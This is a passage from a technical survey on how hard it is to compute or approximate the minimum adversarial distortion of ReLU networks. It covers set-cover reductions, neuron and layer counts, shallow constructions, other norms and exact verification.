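The guarantee is the same as for set cover. Moshkovitz (2015), in *The Projection Games Conjecture and the NP-Hardness of ln n-Approximating Set-Cover*, gives it as ln n + 1 and adds that a more careful analysis by Slavík improves it to ln n − ln ln n + O(1), where O(1) stays bounded as n grows. A minimum fractional cover weighs at most t0, so its weight times 1 − 1/d is a certified lower bound on r0. In the three-element example, this lower bound is 1.5 × ⅔ = 1, and the greedy cover gives an upper bound of 4/3, which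 equals r0.

Slavík's result is another reason to read the theorem as a statement about (1 − ε) ln n for each fixed ε > 0. The greedy algorithm's factor has the form (1 − o(1)) ln n, because ln ln n is negligible compared with ln n for large n. The theorem therefore can't mean that every factor of this form is unachievable on these networks.

The upper bound of about ln n applies only to networks built from set cover instances. Other networks have no list of sets to extract, so this doesn't give an algorithm for ReLU networks in general.

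### What "n neurons" counts

The theorem refers to networks with n hidden nodes, but the n in the proof is the number of elements. Even by the proof's own description there are more nodes than that, because it creates one node for each of the d gates as well as one for each element. It also treats maxima and minima as if single nodes could compute them. A ReLU network has to build them from its own units, using

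max(a, b) = a + max(0, b − a),  min(a, b) = a − max(0, a − b).

Each of these needs one ReLU unit if later units can also receive a directly. The maximum or minimum of k numbers then takes k − 1 units.

Let M be the total number of memberships, counting an element once for each set that contains it. The gates need 2d units, the maxima M − n and the final minimum n − 1, so the whole network has

N = 2d + M − 1

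In the three-element example, d = 3 and M = 6, so the network has 11 ReLU units: six for the gates, three for the maxima and two for the minimum.

This count allows connections that skip layers. If each layer can take input only from the one before it, the network needs two more units to carry the value a forward, because a = max(0, a) − max(0, −a). A direct version of the example then has four hidden layers, with 6, 7, 5 and 3 units, or 21 in total. In general, pairing off the numbers at each step keeps the number of layers logarithmic, and carrying values forward multiplies the unit count by at most a constant times ln d. This adds about ln ln d to the logarithm of the count, which is negligible here.

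The depth still grows with the instance. The string instance with k = 10 needs 20 hidden layers: one for the gates, nine to take the maximum over the 512 sets that contain each element, and ten to take the minimum over 1,023 elements.

The extra units lower the constant in the hardness factor when the factor is written in terms of N instead of n. In the string instance with k = 10, M is 523,776 and N is 525,821. The natural logarithm of N is about 13.2 and that of n is about 6.9, so a factor of ln n would be only about half of ln N.

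That is roughly the worst case when there are no more sets than elements. M is at most nd, so if d ≤ n, then N is at most n² + 2n and ln N is at most about 2 ln n. A factor of (1 − ε) ln n is then at least about half of (1 − ε) ln N. More generally, if d is at most nᵏ for a fixed k, the hardness factor is at least about 1/(k + 1) of ln N. So the bound stays logarithmic in the true number of neurons, though possibly with a smaller constant, as long as the number of sets is polynomial in the number of elements, as it is in the hard instances.

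### Whether the constant 0.99 survives

The constant stays close to 1 only if the hard instances have few enough memberships that ln M is close to ln n. The set cover theorem that Weng and colleagues cite doesn't guarantee this, because it gives the hardness factor in terms of the universe size alone. Dinur and Steurer describe n in their result as the size of the instance, but they count only the elements in the calculation at the end of their proof. Moshkovitz does the same.

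Their constructions do supply what is missing, though neither paper carries out the count. In Dinur and Steurer's instances, an element can lie only in sets that belong to the D second-player questions linked to its block. Each question has at most n₁ possible answers, where n₁ is the size of the game, so each element lies in at most D·n₁ sets. Since a block alone has n₁ᴰ elements, n₁ is at most n^(1/D), and therefore

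M ≤ D · n^(1 + 1/D).

The 2d gate units are too few to matter, because d is at most about n^(2/D). Therefore ln N is at most about (1 + 1/D) ln n, plus a term that doesn't grow with n. As D increases, ln N/ln n approaches 1, so the theorem holds with N in place of n, and approximation within a factor of (1 − ε) ln N is NP-hard for every fixed ε > 0.

The price is a larger D. Since ln n is at most (1 + 1/D) ln m for blocks of m elements, the gap of (1 − 4/D) ln m is at least about

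(1 − 4/D) / (1 + 1/D)² · ln N.

Reaching 0.99 requires a D of about 600, instead of the roughly 500 needed when only elements count. With D = 600, even a game of size 10 would produce blocks of 10⁶⁰⁰ elements. The reduction still runs in polynomial time because D is fixed while the game grows, but the networks it produces are far larger than anyone could build.

Moshkovitz's version has the same structure. Each element again belongs only to sets from D linked questions. Each block has about b^(1/α) elements, where b is the number of blocks and α is the allowed loss in the factor. As α shrinks, the number of elements in a block therefore outgrows the number of sets. According to Moshkovitz, the best factor known under P ≠ NP before these two constructions was about 0.2 ln n.

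### The running time under the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Corollary A.18, the version of the theorem under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, rules out algorithms that run in time 2^(o(nᶜ)) for some constant c > 0. Its one-sentence proof combines the network with Moshkovitz's set cover result.

The full argument starts from a 3SAT formula of length s. For a fixed α between 0 and 1, Moshkovitz's reduction turns the formula into a set cover instance of size n = s^(O(1/α)) on which approximation within (1 − α) ln n would decide whether the formula is satisfiable. The 2018 construction turns that instance into a network of polynomial size. Suppose the number of neurons is at most s^(K/α) for some constant K, and let c = α/K. An algorithm that takes time 2^(o(Nᶜ)) on a network with N neurons would then decide satisfiability in time 2^(o(s)). The hypothesis rules this out. (It is usually stated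 in terms of the number of variables instead of the length of the formula, but the sparsification lemma of Impagliazzo, Paturi and Zane shows that the two versions are equivalent.)

So c depends on α. For the factor 0.99 ln n, α is 0.01 and c is 0.01/K. The corollary is correct for each fixed α, but this proof doesn't give a single c that works for every α.

For networks in this family, no such c exists. Moshkovitz cites an algorithm by Cygan, Kowalik and Wykurz that approximates set cover within (1 − α) ln n in time 2^(O(n^α + polylog n)), where polylog n is a power of ln n. For any fixed c, choosing α below c makes this algorithm faster than the corollary would allow. Because r0 is exactly (1 − 1/d)·t0, the algorithm approximates the distortion of these networks equally well. The algorithm needs the list of sets, so a stronger lower bound might still hold for ReLU networks in general. This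 reduction can't prove one.

The paper's references for the corollary also need a correction. Weng and colleagues write that Moshkovitz's first version relied on the projection games conjecture and that a second version removed that assumption, but both entries in their bibliography are the same 2012 conference paper, which relies on the conjecture. The 2015 journal version avoids the conjecture by using Dinur and Steurer's theorem.

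## Networks with one or two hidden layers

The network in Weng and colleagues' proof gets deeper as the set cover instance grows. Suppose that no element lies in more than f sets, and that each layer compares numbers in pairs. The network then has

1 + ⌈log₂ f⌉ + ⌈log₂ n⌉

hidden layers for the gates, the maxima and the minimum, where the brackets mean rounding up. Accordingly, Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, describe the 2018 theorem as a result for networks with one output and an unbounded number of layers.

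Approximation isn't easier for shallow networks, at least in the worst case, because the set cover argument also works with a single hidden layer.

### Computing maxima in fewer layers

Computing the same maxima in fewer layers makes the network shallower. *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* (Ruess, Hertrich and colleagues, 2026) shows that two hidden layers can compute the maximum of up to 12 numbers exactly, where pairing needs four. For n numbers, its method needs at most ⌈log₆(n/2)⌉ + 1 hidden layers. In the string instance with k = 10, this reduces the whole network from 20 hidden layers to 11.

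They found the two-layer formulas by using a computer to search for a weighted combination of building blocks that equals the overall maximum. Each block compares two sums of pairwise maxima. The order of the inputs doesn't affect a maximum, so they only need to check the combination on sorted inputs. Sorting fixes which input each pairwise maximum equals, so the search becomes a system of linear equations.

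Fewer layers can require many more units. *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum* (2026) gives a network that computes the maximum of six numbers with 17 units in one hidden layer and 41 in the other. Taking maxima in pairs uses three hidden layers but only 9 + 5 + 3 = 17 units. Ruess and colleagues do not limit the width, but a reduction must keep the number of units polynomial.

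Nobody knows whether the depth has to grow. According to *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks* (Wang and Basu, 2026), no continuous piecewise linear function is known to need more than two hidden layers. The hardness proof doesn't depend on the answer, because it only requires a network whose minimum distortion is close to t0, and such a network doesn't have to compute maxima.

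### Two hidden layers

Sums are cheaper than maxima because a single layer can add any number of values. The drawback is that half-chosen sets can add up to a full one, so each input needs a gate. For a number δ between 0 and 1, let

g(u) = max(0, u − 1 + δ)/δ.

This gate is zero up to u = 1 − δ and reaches 1 at u = 1. Let sᵢ be the sum of the gate values for the sets that contain element i, and let

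F(u) = min(1, s₁) + … + min(1, sₙ) − n + ½.

As in the network for yes-or-no inputs, min(1, sᵢ) is 1 minus the shortage max(0, 1 − sᵢ), so F is ½ minus the total shortage. The first hidden layer computes the d gates and the second computes the n shortages, for a total of d + n units. Making each gate level off at 1 would take a second unit per input, for a total of 2d + n, but it wouldn't change F because min(1, sᵢ) already caps sᵢ at 1.

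The query point is the all-zero input, where F = ½ − n. Setting the inputs of a smallest cover to 1 removes every shortage and gives F = ½, so r0 is at most t0.

For the lower bound, suppose that F(u) > 0. The total shortage is then below ½, so every sᵢ is above ½. Each element must therefore belong to a set with a positive gate value, which means an input above 1 − δ. These sets form a cover, so there are at least t0 of them, and each adds more than 1 − δ to the distance. Therefore

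(1 − δ)·t0 ≤ r0 ≤ t0.

In the three-element example with δ = ⅓, choosing {1, 2} and {2, 3} with gate values g₁ and g₂ leaves elements 1 and 3 with shortages 1 − g₁ and 1 − g₂. So g₁ + g₂ must exceed 3/2, and element 2 then has no shortage. A gate value g requires an input of ⅔ + g/3, so the total distance is just above 4/3 + ½ = 11/6. Opening all three gates would take a distance of more than 2, so r0 = 11/6.

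### One hidden layer

With only one hidden layer, there is no room for gates between the inputs and the sums. The network can instead add up the raw inputs and subtract a penalty for every partial choice. The penalty uses a tent function,

T(u) = max(0, u) − 2·max(0, u − ½) + max(0, u − 1),

which rises from 0 at u = 0 to ½ at u = ½, falls back to 0 at u = 1 and is zero everywhere else. Now let sᵢ be the sum of the inputs themselves for the sets that contain element i, and let

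F(u) = min(1, s₁) + … + min(1, sₙ) − n + ½ − d·(T(u₁) + … + T(u_d)).

Every unit reads the inputs directly, so the network has a single hidden layer with n + 3d units.

A smallest cover again gives F = ½ at distance t0. Conversely, if F(u) > 0, the total shortage plus d times the total of the tents is below ½. This has three consequences:

- Each tent value is below 1/(2d), so every input is either below 1/(2d) or above 1 − 1/(2d).
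- The sets with inputs above 1 − 1/(2d) form a cover. If some element were in none of them, its inputs, of which there are at most d, would all be below 1/(2d). Their sum would be below ½ and the element's shortage above ½, which is impossible.
- Each input u in this cover is at least 1 − T(u), and the tents together total less than 1/(2d). The distance is therefore more than t0 − 1/(2d).

So r0 lies between t0 − 1/(2d) and t0, and rounding it up to a whole number gives t0 exactly.

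In the three-element example, the input (1 − a, 1 − b, 0) with small a and b has shortages that add up to a + b and a penalty of 3(a + b), so F is positive when a + b is below ⅛. As a + b approaches ⅛, the distance falls toward 15/8. Raising the third input by a small amount c reduces the shortages by at most 2c but adds 3c to the penalty, so it doesn't help. Choosing all three sets takes a distance of at least 2.5. The minimum distortion is therefore 15/8.

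| Input | ℓ1 distance | F with two hidden layers | F with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| (0.7, 0.7, 0) | 1.4 | −2.1 | −1.9 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | −2.5 | −4 |
| (1, 0.85, 0) | 1.85 | 0.05 | −0.1 |
| (0.95, 0.95, 0) | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1, 0.5) | 2.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

The last two rows show a side effect of the penalty in the one-layer version, where raising an input can lower the output. Half-choosing a third set turns an adversarial example back into an ordinary input. In the published network and the two-layer version, raising an input never lowers the output.

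The tent must be flat outside the range from 0 to 1. The two-unit function ½ − |u − ½|, the negative of Sälzer and Lange's circuit, has the same peak but becomes negative above 1, which would turn the penalty into a reward. With that function, the input (1.2, 0, 0), which represents choosing only one set, would have F = 0.1.

The factor d in front of the tents is larger than necessary. With a factor of 1, the tents still total less than ½ when F is positive. An element with no input above ½ would then have a sum below ½, because T(u) = u between 0 and ½. So the sets with inputs above ½ form a cover, and r0 is at least t0 − ½. All the weights in this version are 0, ±1 or 2, so the hardness doesn't come from large or finely tuned weights.

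Suppose an algorithm approximates r0 within a factor α on networks with one hidden layer. On the version with factor d, its lower bound r is at most t0 and at least (1 − 1/(2d))·t0/α. The algorithm therefore approximates set cover within a factor α/(1 − 1/(2d)), and the extra factor 1/(1 − 1/(2d)) tends to 1 as d grows. So if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates r0 within a factor (1 − ε) ln n on these networks, for any fixed ε > 0. Froese and colleagues had already proved that exact verification is hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

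### What is still easy with one hidden layer

The one-layer network is close to the concave network for which a linear program finds r0. The shortages and most of the tent units enter F with negative weights, so their terms are concave. The only exceptions are the d units max(0, uⱼ − ½), one per input. Once we fix whether each input is above or below ½, these units become linear, and a linear program finds the nearest adversarial example consistent with those choices. The smallest of the 2ᵈ resulting distances is r0. The difficulty therefore comes from making one yes-or-no decision per set, as in set cover.

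The problem is hard only if the number of inputs also grows. Froese and colleagues recall that m hyperplanes divide d-dimensional space into at most about mᵈ regions. In a network with d inputs and m units in a single hidden layer, each unit switches on or off at one hyperplane, so the network is linear on every region. For a fixed d, an algorithm can therefore solve a linear program for each region in polynomial time. This method is impractical for images, which have hundreds of inputs or more.

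### No hidden layers

Without a hidden layer, F(y) = w·y + b for fixed weights w and a constant b, and the minimum distortion has a closed formula. In ℓ1, the best change goes entirely into the coordinate with the largest absolute weight, because that coordinate raises F fastest. The distortion is the margin −F(x) divided by that weight. For a general ℓp norm,

r0 = −F(x)/‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

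The ℓq norm is the dual of the ℓp norm, which means that ‖w‖_q is the most that w·y can increase when y moves an ℓp distance of 1. Weng and colleagues use this fact in their verifiers, which first replace each ReLU with linear bounds.

For F(y) = 3y₁ + 4y₂ − 12 at the query point (0, 0), the margin is 12. The distortion is 12/4 = 3 in ℓ1, 12/5 = 2.4 in ℓ2 and 12/7, or about 1.71, in ℓ∞.

One hidden layer is therefore the smallest depth at which the problem can be hard. Barceló and colleagues' perceptron result follows the same pattern for binary inputs.

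### Neuron counts

The shallow versions also have far fewer units, because the count no longer depends on the number of memberships M.

| Network | Units | Three-element example: hidden layers, units, r0 | String instance with k = 10: hidden layers, units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published, with connections that skip layers | 2d + M − 1 | 4, 11, 4/3 | 20, 525,821 |
| Two hidden layers | d + n | 2, 6, 11/6 | 2, 2,046 |
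| One hidden layer | n + 3d | 1, 12, 15/8 | 1, 4,092 |

This makes it easier to state the hardness factor in terms of the true number of neurons N. For an instance with as many sets as elements, ln N could be nearly twice ln n in the published network. With one hidden layer, N is 4n for such an instance, so ln N is only about 1.4 larger than ln n, which becomes negligible relative to ln n as n grows.

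In Dinur and Steurer's instances, d is tiny compared with n, so N is almost equal to n. A factor of 0.99 ln N then needs a D of about 500 instead of 600. The shallow versions don't need skip connections either, but they keep one connection for each membership, so the weight matrices still have at least M nonzero entries.

### Formulas with more alternations

The published network's structure makes stronger results possible. Its output is a minimum of maxima, which corresponds to a logical formula that is an AND of ORs. The formula is true when every element belongs to at least one chosen set.

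The same translation works for any monotone formula, meaning one built from variables using only AND and OR. It replaces each AND with a minimum and each OR with a maximum, then subtracts 1 from the result. If inputs above 1 count as true and the rest as false, the output is positive exactly when the formula is true. The minimum ℓ1 distortion at the all-zero input is therefore the smallest number of true variables that satisfies the formula.

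Finding this number is the minimum monotone satisfying assignment problem. Dinur and Safra (1999), in *On the hardness of approximating label cover*, studied how its difficulty depends on the number of alternating levels, starting with an AND at the top. With one level, every variable in the AND must be true, so the answer is just their number. Two levels give set cover. With three levels, the factor that Dinur and Safra rule out jumps to

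2^((log n)^(1 − 1/(log log n)ᶜ)) for any c < ½.

This grows faster than any power of log n but more slowly than any power of n. However, Watel and Weisser (2016) point out in *A note on the inapproximability of the Minimum Monotone Satisfying Assignment problem* that n is the size of the problem at the start of the reduction, not the size of the formula. They recalculate the bound and prove that, if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves a factor equal to a fixed power of the logarithm of the number of gates or variables.

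*Approximating Red-Blue Set Cover and Minimum Monotone Satisfying Assignment* (Chlamtáč, Makarychev and Vakilian, 2023) gives algorithms with the best known approximation factors for three or more levels. In the table, G is the number of gates and variables, and the factors for three or more levels omit logarithmic terms.

| Alternating levels | Best known factor | Factor ruled out |
|---|---|---|
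| 1 | exact | none |
| 2 (set cover) | about ln n | (1 − ε) ln n |
| 3 or 4 | G^(1/3) | any power of log G |
| 5 or 6 | G^(2/3) | any power of log G |
| no limit | number of variables | G^(1/3 − ε), under a conjecture |

The last row relies on work by Charikar and co-authors, which Chlamtáč and colleagues cite. It assumes a variant of the Dense-vs-Random conjecture. Roughly, the conjecture is that efficient algorithms can't detect an unusually dense part hidden in a random graph.

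Translating a formula into a ReLU network increases its size only polynomially, so the result for three levels carries over. For ReLU networks in general, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor of ln N, or any fixed power of it, unless P = NP. The problem is therefore much harder to approximate than the 2018 theorem shows, even for networks that always have an adversarial example. The networks built here always have one because setting every variable to true satisfies any monotone formula.

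The extra level of alternation doesn't require a deep network. Two hidden layers are enough for three-level formulas:

- In the first layer, max(0, sum − k + 1) computes an AND of k inputs, and a tent penalty discourages partial choices. The penalty must now also rise above u = 1, since otherwise an input of 2 could make up for a missing input in an AND.
- In the second layer, each OR becomes min(1, sum of its ANDs), and one more unit carries the penalty forward. The output adds up the ORs and subtracts the penalty, as before.

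Let the penalty have weight w, where w is at least the number of ANDs in any one OR. If F is positive, the unweighted penalties total less than 1/(2w). An AND with a missing input is then below 1/(2w), so an OR with no satisfied AND is below ½, and this shortage is too large for F to be positive. Setting the variables with inputs above ½ to true therefore satisfies the formula, and r0 is within 1/(2w) of the smallest number of true variables in any satisfying assignment.

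The jump in hardness from two levels to three is much smaller when few variables need to be true. *On the Approximability of Parameterized Minimum Monotone Satisfying Assignment* (Guruswami, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm for three levels with an approximation factor of about 2ᵏ log n, where k is the optimum. The algorithm is a version of the greedy algorithm. At each step, it sets every variable in one AND to true, choosing the AND that satisfies the most remaining ORs. An optimal solution has only 2ᵏ subsets of variables, so some AND within it satisfies at least 1/2ᵏ of the remaining ORs. For networks built from these formulas, the factor is again logarithmic in n when the minimum distortion is bounded.

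## The same networks measured in other norms

Weng and colleagues claim their hardness result only for ℓ1, but in practice people often measure distortion in other norms. Weng and colleagues design their own verifiers for a general ℓp norm, and they note that Reluplex finds minimum distortions in ℓ∞ and needs an extension to handle ℓ1. Their proof network can be measured in these norms too, but the calculations in the next two subsections are not in their paper. The calculations rely only on the fact that the network's output is positive exactly when the sets with inputs above 1 − 1/d form a cover.

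### Finite p

For finite p, the ℓp norm of an input u is (|u₁|ᵖ + … + |u_d|ᵖ)^(1/p). An adversarial input has at least t0 coordinates above 1 − 1/d, so its p-th powers add up to more than t0·(1 − 1/d)ᵖ. Setting the inputs of a smallest cover just above 1 − 1/d and the rest to 0 comes as close to this sum as we like. Therefore

r0 = (1 − 1/d) · t0^(1/p).

Now suppose an algorithm returns a certified lower bound r with r0/α ≤ r ≤ r0. Dividing r by 1 − 1/d and raising the result to the power p gives a number between t0/αᵖ and t0. A ratio of α for the network therefore becomes a ratio of αᵖ for set cover. If P ≠ NP, the reduction rules out a ratio of

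((1 − ε) ln n)^(1/p)

for every fixed ε > 0. The greedy algorithm again matches this threshold on these networks, because a cover within a factor ln n of the optimum gives a distance within a factor (ln n)^(1/p).

For n = 10,000, the value of 0.99 ln n is about 9.1, and the corresponding factor is about 3.0 in ℓ2, 1.7 in ℓ4 and 1.2 in ℓ10. The result is asymptotic, so these numbers only illustrate how quickly the factor shrinks as p grows. The pth root also appears in the network with one hidden layer, where r0 lies between (1 − 1/(2d))·t0^(1/p) and t0^(1/p).

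The weaker factor comes from using set cover, and starting from a harder problem avoids it. For monotone formulas with three alternating levels, Watel and Weisser rule out approximating the smallest number of true variables in a satisfying assignment within any fixed power of the logarithm, unless P = NP. The distortion of the corresponding network is the p-th root of this number. Taking the root divides the exponent of the logarithm by p, but that exponent can be arbitrarily large. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates the distortion of general ReLU networks within a fixed power of the logarithm in ℓ2 or any other ℓp norm with finite p.

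### ℓ0 and ℓ∞

In ℓ0, an adversarial example must change at least t0 inputs, and setting the t0 inputs of a smallest cover to 1 produces one. The minimum distortion is therefore t0, without the factor 1 − 1/d, and the full logarithmic hardness factor still holds.

The ℓ∞ norm measures only the largest change to any input, so a perturbation that chooses every set is no larger than one that chooses a single set. All the sets together form a cover, so the minimum distortion is 1 − 1/d for every instance, and an algorithm can compute it by counting the inputs. The reduction therefore doesn't show that approximating the distortion is hard in this norm.

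| Norm | r0 | Three-element example | String instance with k = 10 | Factor ruled out, at n = 10,000 and ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | t0 | 2 | 10 | 9.1 |
| ℓ1 | (1 − 1/d)·t0 | 1.333 | 9.990 | 9.1 |
| ℓ2 | (1 − 1/d)·t0^(1/2) | 0.943 | 3.159 | 3.0 |
| ℓ4 | (1 − 1/d)·t0^(1/4) | 0.793 | 1.777 | 1.7 |
| ℓ∞ | 1 − 1/d | 0.667 | 0.999 | none |

ℓ1 suits a counting problem because every additional chosen set adds the same amount to the distance. If chosen inputs equal 1, the second one adds 1 to the ℓ1 distance and so does the hundredth. In ℓ2, the second adds about 0.41 and the hundredth only 0.05, so a cover with twice as many sets is only 1.41 times as far away. Among the ℓp norms with p ≥ 1, only ℓ1 preserves the ratio between the sizes of two covers.

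ℓ0 preserves it too, and it also makes the rounding gate unnecessary. A half-chosen set costs as much in ℓ0 as a whole one, so partial choices save nothing. Even the simple network for yes-or-no inputs has an ℓ0 distortion of exactly t0 when its inputs are real. If no changed input belongs to a set containing some element, that element has a shortage of 1, which is enough to keep the output from being positive. Yet a linear program finds the ℓ1 distortion of this same network.

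### Concave and convex networks

The simple network's output before the final max is concave, so a linear program can find its ℓ∞ distortion too. The program minimises a number r, subject to every input lying between −r and r.

If F is convex instead, the adversarial region can have many separate parts, but the search is still easy in ℓ1. A convex function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner, and the ℓ1 ball of radius r around the query point has only 2d corners, each reached by changing one coordinate by r or −r. If F is not positive at any corner, it is not positive anywhere in the ball, so a verifier can check the whole ball by evaluating the network 2d times.

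In d dimensions, the ℓ∞ ball is a cube with 2ᵈ corners. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, the ℓ1 ball has 1,568 corners and the ℓ∞ ball has about 10²³⁶.

MAX-CUT shows that no shortcut around the 2ᵈ corners is likely in general. Given a graph, create one input per node and let

F(y) = (sum of |yᵢ − yⱼ| over all edges ij) − 1,

with the all-zero input as the query point. This function is convex, and one hidden layer with two ReLU units per edge can compute it. A corner of the cube of radius r sets each input to r or −r, which divides the nodes into two groups. Each edge between the groups contributes 2r to the sum and every other edge contributes nothing. If the largest cut has c edges, the ℓ∞ distortion is therefore 1/(2c), so computing it exactly is NP-hard. In ℓ1, changing one input by r contributes r for each edge at that node, so the distortion is 1 divided by the largest number of edges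 at any node. For a triangle, the distortion is ¼ in ℓ∞ and ½ in ℓ1.

The same contrast appears in work on Lipschitz constants. The Lipschitz constant L of a network is the largest ratio of a change in its output to the size of the input change that causes it. It gives the certified lower bound r0 ≥ −F(x)/L, because the output must rise by at least −F(x) before the decision can flip. For a ReLU network, L is the largest dual norm of the gradient over its linear regions.

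Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, study this constant for input-convex networks, whose weights after the first layer are non-negative. A polytope with a compact description contains all the gradients of such a network, and its corners are gradients, so linear programs over the polytope can find the largest gradient norm. For ℓ1, the dual norm is the largest absolute coordinate, so the method needs only 2d programs, one for each coordinate and sign, and runs in polynomial time. For ℓ∞, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute coordinates, so the method needs 2ᵈ programs, one for each pattern of signs, and takes time exponential in the number of inputs d. In the MAX-CUT network, the constant is the largest number of edges at a node for ℓ1 and 2c for ℓ∞, and the certified bound −F(x)/L equals r0 in both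 norms.

Exact computation appears to be harder in the norms between ℓ1 and ℓ∞ than in either of those two. Das, Froese and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Complexity of Lp-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks*, prove that computing the Lipschitz constant is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs d for every rational p strictly between 1 and ∞, even with one hidden layer. So there is probably no algorithm whose running time is a function of d times a polynomial in the network's size, as there is for ℓ∞. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the exponent of the network's size must grow in proportion to d, as it does when an algorithm enumerates the linear regions. Part of the reason for the difference is that the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls have corners, so a finite list of linear programs covers those cases, while the ℓ2 ball is round and gives no such list. Approximation is easier.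 For any fixed error, Das and colleagues cite algorithms for networks with one hidden layer whose running time is a function of d times a polynomial in the network's size.

ℓ0 reverses the roles of concave and convex networks. If F is convex and has any adversarial example, changing a single input is enough. Otherwise F would be at most zero along every coordinate axis through the query point, and every other point is a weighted average of points on those axes, so convexity would keep F at most zero everywhere.

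| Network | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concave F | hard to approximate within (1 − ε) ln n | linear program | linear program |
| Convex F | 1, if an adversarial example exists | 2d corners | NP-hard to compute exactly |
| Published set cover network | hard to approximate within (1 − ε) ln n | hard to approximate within (1 − ε) ln n | always 1 − 1/d |

### Exact verification in every norm

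Marro and Lombardi (2023) prove in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* that exact verification, which means deciding whether an adversarial example exists within a given radius, is NP-complete for ReLU networks without restrictions on their shape. The result holds in ℓ∞ and in every ℓp with finite p > 0. Their proof translates a 3SAT formula into a classifier with two classes.

The classifier has one input per variable, and the variable is true if its input is above ½ and false otherwise. The query point is (½, …, ½) and the ℓ∞ radius is ½, so the inputs within this radius form the cube [0, 1]ᵈ, which contains every assignment. The network converts each input to a truth value, evaluates the formula and returns class 1 if the formula is true. The query point represents the all-false assignment, which might satisfy the formula, so the network puts this point in class 0 as a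 special case. An adversarial example therefore exists within the radius exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

The conversion to truth values needs a jump from 0 to 1, which a continuous network cannot produce. Marro and Lombardi therefore assume that inputs have a fixed size and fixed precision. Every input fits in a fixed number of bits, and any two different inputs are at least some distance μ apart. Image formats and 32-bit numbers satisfy this assumption, but the set of all rational numbers in an interval does not. The gate

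(max(0, z) − max(0, z − μ))/μ

is 0 for z ≤ 0 and 1 for z ≥ μ, and the assumption guarantees that z never falls between the two. The assumption also puts the problem in NP, because the adversarial example itself then serves as a short proof. One of the printed gates needs a correction. The OR gate returns 1 even when both of its inputs are 0, but applying the gate above to their sum gives the right answer.

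For finite p, the corners of the cube can lie outside the ball of radius ½. With four variables, they are at an ℓ2 distance of 1 from the query point. But the truth values depend only on which side of ½ each input lies, so smaller changes can represent the same assignment. Moving each of the four inputs by ¼ gives a point at a distance of exactly ½, if the input format can represent the new values.

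*Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) avoids the assumption about precision for ℓ1 and ℓ∞. Linear inequalities describe the balls in these norms, so linear programming can check a proposed list of active units even when the inputs are real numbers. The ℓ2 ball is round, so the argument doesn't apply to it directly, but a convex quadratic program can find the nearest suitable point for a given list, also in polynomial time.

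Wurm also gives a way to extend exact hardness from ℓ1 to the other norms with p ≥ 1. Extra layers in front of the network move every input into the ℓ1 ball of radius r and leave inputs already inside it unchanged. They go through the coordinates in order and limit each one's absolute value to what remains of r. With r = 1, for example, (0.7, −0.7) becomes (0.7, −0.3). The ℓ1 ball lies inside the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls of the same radius, so the new network has an adversarial example within distance r in those norms exactly when the old one has one within ℓ1 distance r. The printed formula has a sign error that affects negative coordinates, so with r = 1 it sends −2 to −3 instead of −1.

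For some other classifiers, whether exact verification is hard depends on the norm. *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studies sums of decision stumps, each of which compares one input with a threshold and returns one of two values. In ℓ∞, an attacker can choose the best change to each input separately. In ℓ0, every changed input counts equally, so the attacker can rank the inputs by their effect. Verification takes polynomial time in both cases. For every finite p > 0, the sizes of the changes count toward a shared limit, and the problem becomes NP-complete. The proof uses the knapsack problem of choosing items with a large total value and a limited total weight. An item of weight w becomes a threshold at distance w^(1/p), so that the p-th powers of the changes add up to the total weight.

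### Why exact hardness does not give a factor

MAX-CUT is NP-hard to solve exactly but easy to approximate, and the same is true of the ℓ∞ distortion of the network built from it. A simple algorithm finds a cut at least half as large as the largest one. A cut with b edges gives an adversarial example at a distance just above 1/(2b), so the algorithm approximates the distortion within a factor of 2. The distortion of the sums of decision stumps in the knapsack proof can be approximated even more closely. Finding it means finding the smallest total weight that reaches a required value, and known polynomial-time algorithms can approximate that weight within any fixed factor above 1.

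Proving a hardness factor in ℓ∞ therefore requires a construction that keeps the distortions for satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas far apart. Marro and Lombardi's construction does this, because an unsatisfiable formula gives a network with no adversarial example at any distance, though they don't state this gap in their theorem.

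## Networks for which no approximation factor is achievable

If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the minimum adversarial distortion r0 within any finite factor, which is a much stronger result than ruling out a logarithmic factor. In Marro and Lombardi's construction, r0 is infinite for an unsatisfiable formula and finite for a satisfiable one. An algorithm with a finite guaranteed ratio α must return infinity when r0 is infinite, because r0/α is then infinite too, and a finite number when r0 is finite. It would therefore decide whether the formula is satisfiable, no matter how large α is.

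The construction uses several hidden layers and fixed-precision inputs, but the same result holds for networks with one hidden layer and real inputs. A small change to the construction also rules out exponentially large approximation factors, even for networks that always have an adversarial example.

### Networks that may never be positive

In their 2024 paper on injectivity and surjectivity, Froese and colleagues study the problem of deciding whether a network's output is positive for any input at all. They take a graph with a whole number wᵢⱼ, positive or negative, on each edge, create one input per node, and let

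φ(y) = sum of wᵢⱼ·|yᵢ − yⱼ| over all edges ij.

Apart from the constant, this is the MAX-CUT network with weighted edges, so it has one hidden layer.

If the inputs of some group of nodes are 1 and the rest are 0, φ is the total weight of the edges that leave the group, which is the weight of that cut. For any other input, each gap between neighbouring values in sorted order divides the nodes into those above it and those below it, and φ is the sum, over all gaps, of the gap's length times the weight of its cut. So φ is positive somewhere exactly when some cut has positive weight.

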